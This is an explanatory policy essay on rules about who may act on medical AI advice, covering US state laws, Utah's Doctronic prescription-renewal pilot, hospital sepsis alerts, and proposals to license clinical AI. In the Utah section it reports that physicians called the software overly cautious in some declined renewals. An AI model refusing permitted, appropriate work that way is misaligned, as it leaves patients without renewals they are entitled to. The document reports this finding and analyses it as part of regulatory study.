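Like the US criteria, both countries' rules depend on what the maker intends and leave hospitals to decide which professionals open the software. Neither rule distinguishes between an oncologist and a physiotherapist.

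### State laws in the US

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates how insurers use software to decide whether to pay for a treatment a doctor has requested. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" in the request may do that. The reviewer must also consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history.

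A licence alone does not satisfy the competence requirement. A licensed dermatologist who rejects a request for heart surgery probably fails the test. The law deliberately restricts only denials and still lets software approve requests, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can deprive the patient of treatment. The law's weak point is that a physician's signature does little to show whether they read each file or accepted a long queue of proposed denials with barely a look.

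Illinois restricted AI in therapy in August 2025 through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the law firm Hooper Lundy describes as one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, even under a therapist's supervision. It may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, and it may help with notes and scheduling.

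The Act therefore requires approval for plans but bans conversations outright. One reason to treat them differently is that a therapist can correct a plan before the client sees it, but cannot approve each sentence of a live exchange. The Act is less useful against general chatbots that people consult about their distress but whose makers do not offer them as therapy.

None of these laws in Texas, California or Illinois gives nurses an explicit right to override automated advice at the bedside. The closest provision is the EU's Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to disregard the output, but it covers a nurse only if the hospital chooses that nurse as overseer.

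### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah, by contrast, is letting software take over a task that state law reserves for licensed people, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that the state does this by temporarily waiving its rules on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

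The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month period in which Doctronic's software may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The original list of drugs it could renew contained 192.

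The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software compares the details with Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient about the drug's effects, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It approves the renewal if the answers fit the guidelines, and otherwise a physician decides. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's physicians.

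The physicians' part shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The move from phase one to phase two, which is the step from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, matters most because a physician can no longer stop a bad renewal. She can still discover it afterward, but the patient may already be taking the drug.

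Renewals are routine, but not all the drugs are mild, and the list includes the blood thinner apixaban. Under the US labelling, the dose for an irregular heart rhythm is halved if a patient meets two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, or raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. A woman who weighs 60 kg or less and has just turned 80 may therefore need half her usual dose, even though her prescription hasn't changed. The software would have to detect this and refer her to a physician.

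The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a similar concern in a letter of 20 April, warning that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It recommended suspending the pilot immediately and objected that the state had not consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill in phase one. This reply addresses the concern for phase one but not for the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

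Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

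Of every 100 renewals the software recommended, about three were ones that neither physician would have authorised on the information it had gathered. Those three would not necessarily have harmed patients. But in phase two all 100 would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them, and in phase three the monthly sample would probably miss most of the three.

When the software declined to renew for clinical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and otherwise called it overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would save patients some trouble, but it might let through more doubtful renewals, and the 97% figure would no longer apply to the system in use.

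The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were also judging a finished recommendation, which makes agreement easier than if they had started from the patient's answers alone. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials report that reviewers agree with the software as often as with one another, that an outside evaluation has begun, and that the state has removed one drug from the list.

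At about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about renewals that physicians had authorised, but it is not evidence about renewals without physician authorisation. Outside testers who tried to mislead the software found possible weaknesses, which the office thinks typical users are unlikely to trigger. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

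The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require the software to have access to the patient's health record, and compares that with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since a busy doctor may renew a drug without speaking to the patient, but she or a colleague often has the record, including the latest kidney test. The slides list stronger requirements for records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

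Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that Utah is expanding the approach with pilots at three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. Officials have about 40 further proposals to assess. One long-term model they are considering resembles a physician's licence, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and discipline by the licensing division.

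### A sepsis alert on a hospital ward

Most role restrictions in a hospital are settings in the electronic health record. Suppose a nurse is caring for a man two days after bowel surgery, and over six hours his heart rate rises from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125. In an interview, Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, uses these readings to explain how software can help detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). A simple alarm sounds only at 125, but a model can follow the trend and combine it with a borderline fever, a nurse's note about vomiting and an old wound infection in the record.

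A nurse sees the model's alert because her login is linked to her role. US privacy rules require hospitals to give each user a unique identifier. Role-based access fails when staff share a session. If a doctor leaves a screen open and a nurse uses it, she has the doctor's permissions, and the system records her actions under his name. Staff share sessions mainly to save time, so a quick badge reader may prevent more sharing than another warning would.

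The nurse's role also determines which functions she sees. She might see a risk score and a prompt to examine the patient, while the physician's screen also offers a set of antibiotic orders. This fits their scopes of practice, but the hospital can hide too much information. If the nurse sees only a red banner, she cannot tell whether the alert reflects a real trend or a mistyped heart rate. Access can also be out of date, for example when a temporary nurse has a general account that does not show the alert.

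Order permissions may let a nurse prepare an antibiotic order, but the system holds it until a prescriber signs. Hospitals usually allow an exception for spoken orders, because a doctor whose hands are occupied with a patient cannot type. If nurses start to enter antibiotics as spoken orders after every alert and doctors confirm them later, the nurses are making the decision, even though no one chose to give it to them.

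A standing protocol openly gives part of the decision to the nurse, who can begin specified care without an order for that patient. Examples are taking blood cultures and measuring lactate, which can rise when tissues get too little oxygen. In hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must approve such protocols and review them regularly. The protocols must follow recognised guidelines, and a responsible practitioner must sign the resulting orders promptly.

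The protocol fails with patients its writers did not have in mind. This man's heart might be racing because of pain or internal bleeding. Blood tests would do him little harm, but a protocol that also gave him a large volume of intravenous fluid could be dangerous if he had severe heart failure.

The physician then reviews and signs the orders. If she receives twenty alerts in a shift and most are false, she may start to approve the orders from her phone without opening the chart. The record would look the same as if she had reviewed them carefully. The timing of the signature also matters, as in Utah. If the patient is allergic to an antibiotic, a review before the first dose can prevent the mistake, but one two hours later can only stop the second dose.

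If the physician does not answer, the nurse needs someone else to call, usually a rapid response team of intensive care staff. This route fails if the system sends the alert to a doctor who has gone home. It can also fail if the team comes only for patients with an alert, because the team will not see patients the model misses. The nurse should be able to call the team whenever a patient looks ill to her, whatever the score.

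Afterwards, the hospital can audit the log to see who opened the alert, how soon they acted and how often people dismissed it. An audit of alerts alone misses patients who had sepsis but never triggered one, so the hospital also has to check the records of patients whose final diagnosis was sepsis. Shared logins make the audit unreliable too, because the log then records the wrong people.

None of these controls apply if the nurse types the man's readings into a general chatbot on her own phone. The chatbot has no reliable information about her role or the hospital's protocols, and the hospital has no record of the question. If the answer reassures her and she waits an hour, the physician may never learn why. A ban will prevent some of this, but if nurses use the chatbot because the hospital's own tool gives them a number without reasons, a better display or an approved chat tool inside the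 patient record would prevent more.

Liu and Liu suggest that hospitals also write an "automation scope of practice" for the software, listing what it may do and under which conditions. The hospital would withdraw or reduce a permission when a condition fails. For instance, the sepsis model might be allowed to order a lactate test by itself only while it is receiving up-to-date laboratory results.

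### Training for each role

Many of these failures involve people who have the right login but do not know what the tool requires of them. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025. They recommend that hospitals give clinicians and other staff training specific to their roles, including on the limits of the tools they use.

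Professional bodies concentrate on clinicians' responsibility for their decisions. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians should be able to give a reason for following an AI recommendation, and that following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The American Nurses Association holds that AI does not replace nurses' judgement and that nurses remain accountable for their decisions. A nurse can therefore be accountable for following an alert even if the hospital has not given nurses clear authority to ignore it.

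In Hagland's interview, Goettl complains that developers often employ physicians but not nurses, and that hospitals then give nurses tools that may add work without solving a problem. He wants two kinds of nurse to help introduce a tool: an informatics specialist, who understands how an alert moves through the record, and a triage nurse, who knows what happens when it arrives while the nurse is examining a patient.

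Useful training for the sepsis model would differ by role. Nurses would practise on cases the model had missed and learn when they are allowed to depart from the protocol. Physicians would need to know how often alerts are false on their own ward, and pharmacists would need to know which antibiotic orders come with the model's suggestion already filled in. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that a course alone may not be enough. A hospital could also include a few model errors in its simulation exercises and see who catches them.

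## Arguments for and against restricting automated advice by role

Medical associations, developers and scholars disagree about how far qualified staff should control automated advice. Many stated their positions in October 2026, in letters to the FDA about its discussion paper on generative AI. The FDA asked mainly about the software, but several letters also bear on who should be allowed to act on the software's advice.

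### Knowledge of the field

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants a "qualified human" to be able to intervene in nearly every medical decision that AI influences. The policy, reprinted in Tyroch's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The greater the possible harm, the earlier in the patient's care the physician should step in.

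A wrong recommendation is most dangerous when it looks reasonable, because someone who doesn't know the alternatives is unlikely to question it. On this view, only people who know the field should act on automated advice. The FDA's discussion paper applies similar reasoning to patients, suggesting that tools for them may need tighter control because limited expertise can make errors harder to recognise, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

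This reasoning supports a test of competence, but the AMA's definition also requires a physician's licence. A pharmacist who routinely checks doses might spot a tenfold overdose sooner than many doctors, yet would not count as qualified. A strict reading of the definition also excludes many physicians. A family doctor who asks a language model how to treat a rare sarcoma could not provide that treatment unaided, and clinicians send OpenEvidence many questions from outside their fields. Expertise also does not guarantee that a user will catch bad advice, as the mammography experiment showed.

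In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and health systems, urges the FDA not to presume that a tool is riskier because its user is a patient. Information to discuss at a future appointment carries less risk than advice to change a dose today. The Chamber wants the agency to consider whether anyone reviews the output before it affects care, and how qualified that reviewer is. It agrees with the AMA that a reviewer's qualifications matter, but not that almost every decision needs a physician.

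### Someone to answer for the decision

The AMA also argues from accountability. Unlike software, a licensed clinician can explain her decision to an injured patient, usually carries insurance that can compensate the patient, and can lose her licence if she is dangerous. AMA delegates voted in 2026 to seek laws requiring autonomous tools to work only at the direction of the treating physician (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said there must always be "meaningful physician oversight".

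But someone other than the person who reads the advice can be held responsible for a mistake. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups asked the FDA in their October letters to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Under the AMA's policy, developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and insure themselves against it.

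Physicians would then keep control while makers carried much of the liability. This is convenient for physicians, but it is coherent, because each party could answer for what it was in a position to know. The maker can find out how often the software errs over thousands of cases, while the physician can find out that a particular patient's kidneys are failing. Responsibility is harder to assign when both contributed to an error, for instance when the software recommends the wrong drug and a hurried physician approves it.

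*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing AI much as states license clinicians, and suggests how to divide liability in advance. The supervising clinician and institution are liable for higher-risk functions, according to a table from the proposal reproduced by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Liability shifts to the developer as the software gains autonomy, for example in lower-risk functions. This would settle who pays after an injury, but even if developers accepted all the liability, patients would still want someone able to catch the error before it harmed them.

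### Cheaper staff with software

If any employee may use a tool, a hospital might decide that it no longer needs its more expensive employees. Managers see the savings in wages immediately, but patients may not notice that their care has got worse. Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, addressed part of this concern in a resolution submitted to an AMA section in March 2026. It asked the AMA to draft model legislation against using AI as a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". Tyroch was concerned with software replacing physicians, but a less-trained employee who follows software's advice could also replace them.

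In an interview with Penn LDI, where he is a researcher, Alon Bergman argues that AI needs to replace clinicians in some tasks. He says that AI can help existing clinicians see more patients, but that this cannot close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians and may worsen burnout. In his view, only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would add capacity.

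The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, suspects that professions use safety rules to protect their income. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would create a state board to license AI services and require a two-thirds vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. Professions do have a financial interest in such rules, but so do the companies that would sell the services.

Replacing qualified staff with less qualified workers who use automated advice harms patients only if care gets worse. In Kano, feedback from a language model barely improved community health workers' plans, so replacing the physicians there with assisted workers would probably have lowered the quality of care. A role restriction would apply equally in a village that never had a physician, where there is nobody to replace. Requiring employers to show equally good results before they remove a qualified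 post would address the problem more directly, but few have the data to do so.

Another, slower risk is the "deskilling or never-skilling" of clinicians, which Eric Bressman, in the same interview, lists among the possible consequences of AI. If hospitals employ fewer specialists, they also train fewer, and may eventually have nobody who can tell that the software is failing. Reserving decisions for specialists would keep them in practice, but only if they still make some decisions themselves rather than just approving the software's.

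### Rare and severe errors

A model with good average accuracy can still make a few disastrous mistakes. *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Awesome Capital's repost of a Medscape article, quotes Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, on proposals to license AI. He uses the phrase "fragile frontier" for the way a model can excel on one test and fail badly on another. He was not defending role restrictions, but his point supports them because, if testing cannot find every serious failure in advance, the patient's last protection is someone who recognises the failure when it happens.

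Physician review can be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, because some errors are much worse than others. Suppose software makes one potentially fatal recommendation in every 1,000 and is otherwise right. A physician catches half of the potentially fatal recommendations and needlessly overrides 1% of the good ones. Over 100,000 recommendations, she stops 50 potentially fatal errors and overturns 999 good recommendations. Her review is worthwhile if a potentially fatal error is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless override, as it is for most routine advice.

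The assumption that she would catch half of the fatal recommendations is weak, because if she handles 20 recommendations a day, she will see a fatal one only about once every 50 working days, after roughly 1,000 good ones. A fixed limit in the software is more dependable for catching errors that someone can describe beforehand, such as a tenfold overdose.

Monitoring has to find the remaining errors. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association has told the FDA that gaps remain in how the agency monitors AI devices after hospitals start using them. The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, wants risk assessment to continue throughout a product's life. Closing those gaps or continuing risk assessment could reveal a pattern of errors that no single clinician would notice, though only after some patients had been exposed to it. McCoy adds that clinicians working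 without AI make such errors all the time, so requiring perfection could keep useful tools from patients.

### Patients with no clinician

Restricting a tool to qualified users denies its help to everyone in places where no qualified user is available. ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, made an argument that implies this in its October letter to the FDA. According to Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, the group endorsed the agency's proposal to grade risk by the software's autonomy and the severity of harm from a wrong output. It also asked the FDA to compare each tool with the care patients would realistically receive without it. In rural and low-income areas, that may mean waiting several months or getting no care at all.

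The comparison is fair, but a tool can fail it, as language models did in the British study of people judging symptoms. Bad advice can also deprive patients of available care, because a falsely reassured patient may give up her place on the waiting list. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to count both the harm of sending patients to a doctor needlessly and the harm of failing to send those who need one.

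Scarcity also justifies only an exception for places without clinicians, not a general right of access. It gives a city hospital no reason to bypass a specialist who is on site. Whoever grants the exception would have to define a shortage and make sure that employers did not create one by leaving posts empty.

### What a licence measures

Some work requires a licence but little of the training behind it. *Bottom of License*, an essay in the newsletter Always On Call, argues that many medical tasks "just barely" need a professional licence and that patients could do them with AI. Using licences to decide who may check advice has a similar problem. If some nurses catch more errors than some physicians, a rule based on licences could exclude better checkers than some of those it admits. Experience is also a rough measure, and in the skin-lesion experiment it predicted little about who gained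 from the software.

Hospitals still have practical reasons to use licences. Anyone can check a licence in minutes, while measuring how well a person catches errors takes much longer. Unlike a test score, a licence also subjects its holder to professional discipline. It can therefore be a sensible minimum requirement, as long as the hospital does not treat it as proof of competence in every field. California's law on insurance decisions requires a reviewer who is both licensed and competent in the clinical issue.

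### Overriding good advice

As software becomes more accurate, a reviewing physician has fewer errors to correct and may wrongly override more of its good recommendations. Once the software is accurate enough, giving the final say to a physician, even a specialist, could produce worse decisions than accepting the software's recommendations.

The Cicero Institute's bill would let licensed software diagnose and prescribe without a person supervising each case, and would require the software to at least match human safety benchmarks. The institute argues from shortages of clinicians, not from harm caused when users override the software's advice, but evidence of such harm would strengthen its case.

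This is an argument against letting anyone override the software freely, but it does not show that more kinds of staff should have access. In the chest X-ray experiment, the less specialised physicians also made more errors when the advice was right. Less specialised users could therefore reject more good advice if given access, unless the hospital limited their power to do so. The hospital could require a second opinion before anyone overrides a type of recommendation with a strong record of accuracy, though this would also delay the correction of real errors.

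### Review in name only

A physician with an hour to sign 300 recommendations has 12 seconds for each. She can satisfy a rule requiring physician approval, but she can protect patients only from obvious errors. Bergman's warning about burnout applies here, because a clinician who uses AI to handle more patients also has more output to check. Bressman wants academic hospitals to study automation bias, which can make a reviewer less useful even when she has enough time.

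A doctor's signature may be worse than none if the doctor signs without checking the order. Because a doctor has signed it, a nurse might not question the order, and the software's maker can blame the doctor if the order turns out to be wrong.

Defenders of review can answer that a hospital should fix bad review instead of abandoning it. The AMA's policy calls for "specified" points at which a qualified person intervenes, so the hospital has to decide beforehand where human judgement is required. It could also limit how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour, plant known errors among them and record how many she finds. If she finds almost none, the hospital should stop counting her approval as a safeguard. But these measures cost money, and a hospital that requires review only to comply with a rule has little reason to pay for them.

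AMA policy holds that anyone who mandates the use of AI in a way that prevents clinicians from reducing harm should bear the liability. That might include a hospital that causes bad review by demanding 300 signatures an hour.

### Unapproved tools

The Cicero Institute expects people to use AI in health care whatever legislators do. It concludes that the only choice is whether they use it inside or outside the regulated system, and blames restrictive laws for the spread of unregulated consumer tools. The same could happen within a hospital if a nurse without access to the approved tool asks a chatbot on her phone.

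This is a good reason to give her a useful tool, though not necessarily the one she was barred from. A hospital could reserve a chemotherapy ranking for oncologists and still give every nurse an approved assistant that searches drug references and local protocols. Goettl complained to Hagland that developers overlook nurses, and staff have more reason to look elsewhere if the approved tools suit someone else's job.

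### Three cases for the alternatives

Role is only one basis for deciding who may act on advice. A hospital or regulator could instead test users, send hard cases to specialists, supervise less-trained users or license the software. These approaches would work differently in three cases:

- A primary care physician in a remote clinic opens the chemotherapy ranking. The nearest oncologist is four hours away by road.
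- At 3 a.m., a ward nurse receives a sepsis alert for a man recovering from bowel surgery.
- Software receives a request to renew the blood thinner apixaban for a woman of low weight who has just turned 80, so her usual dose may now be too high.

### Testing the user

Under a certification scheme, anyone who catches enough planted errors may use the tool, whatever their profession. This suits the sepsis alert best, because many nurses face the same kind of decision and can practise on the same cases. A remote physician who sees two or three cancer patients a year would have to be tested on many different cancers to use the ranking occasionally. For the renewal, the only people a hospital could certify are those who review the software's decisions, so the test would not help if nobody reviewed this woman's renewal.

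Testing one person reliably takes a long time. To measure the share of errors a nurse catches to within about ten percentage points, a hospital needs about 100 planted errors. If one case in ten contains an error, she must work through 1,000 cases, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. Planting errors in a higher share of cases would shorten the test but make her more suspicious than she would be on the ward.

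The hospital could give 50 nurses 20 cases each instead. It would then know roughly how well nurses with that training perform, but very little about any one of them. Certifying the whole group on this evidence would amount to a role restriction, though one based on results instead of job titles.

The employer would pay for the staff's time. The software's maker could supply the cases, but somebody independent should choose them, since the maker would benefit from an easy test. The hospital would have to repeat the test after any update that changed the kinds of error the software makes.

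### Sending hard cases to a specialist

Routing reserves specialists for the cases most likely to need them. Suppose software is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and flags 20 cases as hard, including 7 of the 10 errors. If a specialist reviews the 20 flagged cases, corrects 6 of the 7 errors, and changes none of the correct recommendations, 4 errors remain.

The three unflagged errors reach patients without her seeing them, so the benefit of routing depends on how well the software or its user recognises a hard case. The apixaban case is easy to recognise, because the software can refer every patient on the drug who turns 80 to a physician. In the remote clinic, the physician could send the ranking and the patient's kidney results to the oncologist, who might answer without the patient having to travel. Routing helps the man with possible sepsis only if someone qualified is on duty at 3 a.m., because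 an answer later in the morning may be too late.

Specialists and their employers would bear most of the cost unless insurers paid for remote advice. Patients would wait longer if the software flagged too many cases.

### Supervised use

In supervised use, a less-trained person works with the tool while a qualified clinician directs or checks the work. The policy that AMA delegates adopted is a version of this that puts the treating physician in charge. On the ward at night, the nurse could begin the approved tests and call the doctor before giving antibiotics. The remote physician could treat the cancer patient under an oncologist's direction, and a physician could approve the apixaban renewal before the pharmacy received it.

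This is the easiest of the four approaches to introduce, because hospitals already supervise trainees this way. The supervisor can also give a user more freedom as the user proves reliable. But supervisors need enough time to review the patient's details and enough authority to change the plan. Employers pay for that time, and, as Bergman objects, the number of available clinicians still limits how many patients such a system can serve. A remote clinic with an unreliable telephone line may have no supervision when it needs it.

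### Licensing the software

In April 2026, Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a plan in *JAMA* to license autonomous clinical AI. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The software would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three stages of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialist exams. Clinicians would then supervise it for a set number of patients and review its cases.

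A system that performed well would receive a licence for particular tasks in that setting, lasting one or two years. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician, and it would hand over cases that looked serious or fell outside its licence. The earlier proposal by Bressman and colleagues has similar stages. It also lets hospitals decide which licensed functions to allow locally and provides for a public database of models that have been disciplined.

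Leading models already outscore physicians on some written cases, so the exam alone might exclude few of them. The supervised period would be more informative. McCoy warns that exams written for people may not suit software that works very differently from a human mind. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would rather test a device on the specific tasks it is meant to perform than make broad claims about its competence. In its discussion paper, the FDA considers exam-style tests, supervised pilots and periodic re-evaluation, according to DHInsights.

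It may also be unclear who should hold the licence, because one company may build the underlying model, another adapt it for medicine and a third add features. The editorial published with the first proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, lists choosing a responsible party and finding regulators with enough expertise among the main difficulties.

Supporters of licensing disagree about who should issue the licences. Bergman wants Congress to create a federal office whose certification would bind the states. The Cicero Institute wants states to issue them, with a decision within 90 days of a complete application and a presumption that AI services are allowed unless someone identifies a specific risk. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) calls the state's pilot of automated prescription renewals a "flawed regulatory playbook", and Bressman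 has separately urged states to set clear standards instead of leaving the terms to developers. CTA, a technology trade association, says that differing state, federal and international rules already raise costs. Some physicians oppose licensing AI at all. Tyroch's resolution asked for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI, but the AMA's delegates decided only to have the association study the subject.

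Licensing suits the apixaban renewal well because the task is narrow, and the licence could require a check of the patient's age, weight and kidney function. A cautious regulator might license software to rank chemotherapy drugs but require an oncologist to choose one, which would restore the role restriction as a condition of the licence. The sepsis alert probably does not need licensing. According to Penn LDI, the FDA's existing device process works best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer.

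Bergman would fund the federal office through fees on developers, who would presumably pass some of the cost on to hospitals and insurers. Hospitals would also have to staff the supervised period and test the software on their own patients, which Bergman calls "nonnegotiable". That would be hard for the rural clinic in his example. If it had 2,000 visits a year and the software made one serious error per 1,000 visits, the clinic would expect only two a year, too few to tell whether the software was getting worse. It would have to pool its results with other clinics, and someone would have to pay to collect them.
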